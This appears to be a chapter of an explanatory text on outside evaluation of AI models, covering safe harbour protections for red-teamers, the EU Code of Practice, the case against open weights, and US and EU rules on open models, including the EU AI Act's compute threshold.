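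### Protection for uninvited testers

Most people who might want to examine a closed model will never be invited to. They can open an ordinary account, but trying to make the model misbehave may break the terms of service, and the company can suspend them or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith.

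The *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The *technical safe harbour* protects their accounts from suspension. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both send it harmful requests. The proposal would therefore let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that a company couldn't protect only the ones it likes. Anyone the company suspends would get a proper appeal.

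The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides for some outside scrutiny of closed models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not endangering public safety and following the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

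This is better than relying on goodwill, but the company still sets the criteria for suitable evaluators. The promise doesn't cover someone who tests a model from an ordinary account without applying.

US protection is patchier. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But showing that a chatbot gives racist advice may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around technical protections to study generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was companies' control over their own platforms, which copyright law could not fix.

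### The case against relying on openness

People can examine a downloaded model without an account, so they can't be sued for breaking an account's terms, though the model's licence may still restrict them. The strongest objections to openness concern its effects on people other than those examining the model.

The public can examine a model's weights only after the developer publishes them, and by then the developer can no longer correct every copy. The UK and US institutes reported on Kimi K3 only four days before its weights were due to be released, so any flaw that took longer to find would already have been in thousands of downloaded copies.

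A developer also can't take a published model back from people who misuse it. A company that runs a closed model can close an abuser's account or tighten a filter overnight. Seger and colleagues argue that open-source software has usually helped defenders more than attackers, but that this balance is likely to reverse as models become more capable. Attackers can study a published model and retrain it for their own purposes, while repairs are slow and uncertain. Someone using a flaw to cause harm also has no reason to install the corrected version.

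The people who examine a model are rarely the ones who suffer if publishing it causes harm. Researchers get papers, companies get a free model, and hobbyists get something to experiment with. The victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the model the attacker used. Children whose pictures people alter with modified image generators had no say in whether anyone published the original generators. A developer who consults only the people who download its models will therefore hear too little about the harms.

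These objections deserve more weight for some models than for others. Publishing a small Olmo model adds little to what a criminal can already do. Kimi K3 is a harder case, because it occasionally completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network. If a model could do this reliably against well-defended networks, later scrutiny could not make up for having published it.

The replies are weaker on misuse than on who gets to judge. A closed model's safeguards can fail too, as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed, but its developer can respond, while the publisher of open weights can't. Closed access also lets a few companies that earn money from the models decide what outsiders may investigate, which evidence they may show and whether a result is serious enough to delay a release. Whether a model is closed or open, the people it harms don't choose who examines it.

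Governments could take some of that judgement away from the companies. Seger and colleagues recommended that governments enforce safety measures for the riskiest models using, for example, licensing, liability and fines. Auditors with a legal right to see a company's records would depend less on the company inviting them back, and MINT Lab reports that auditors' access is becoming a legal obligation. It also reports that the governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, a bill that had been endorsed by AVERI, a nonprofit working on AI audits.

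### What the law says about open models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and the internet, reported on models with widely available weights. It judged them by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

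That advice came from the Biden administration and is no longer current policy. In January 2025, that administration issued an export rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models and leaves the decision to publish to the developer. No federal law requires a licence to publish a model's weights.

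The government has been more cautious about individual closed models, as when it approved customers for GPT-5.6. It can't control access to published weights this way, because anyone can download them.

Some state laws cover both open and closed models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

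The EU regulates small open models less strictly than large ones. Its AI Act excuses developers from some of the documentation they would otherwise have to give regulators and business customers if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. A research-only licence doesn't qualify. Like developers of closed models, they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

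This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A standard estimate of that number is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.
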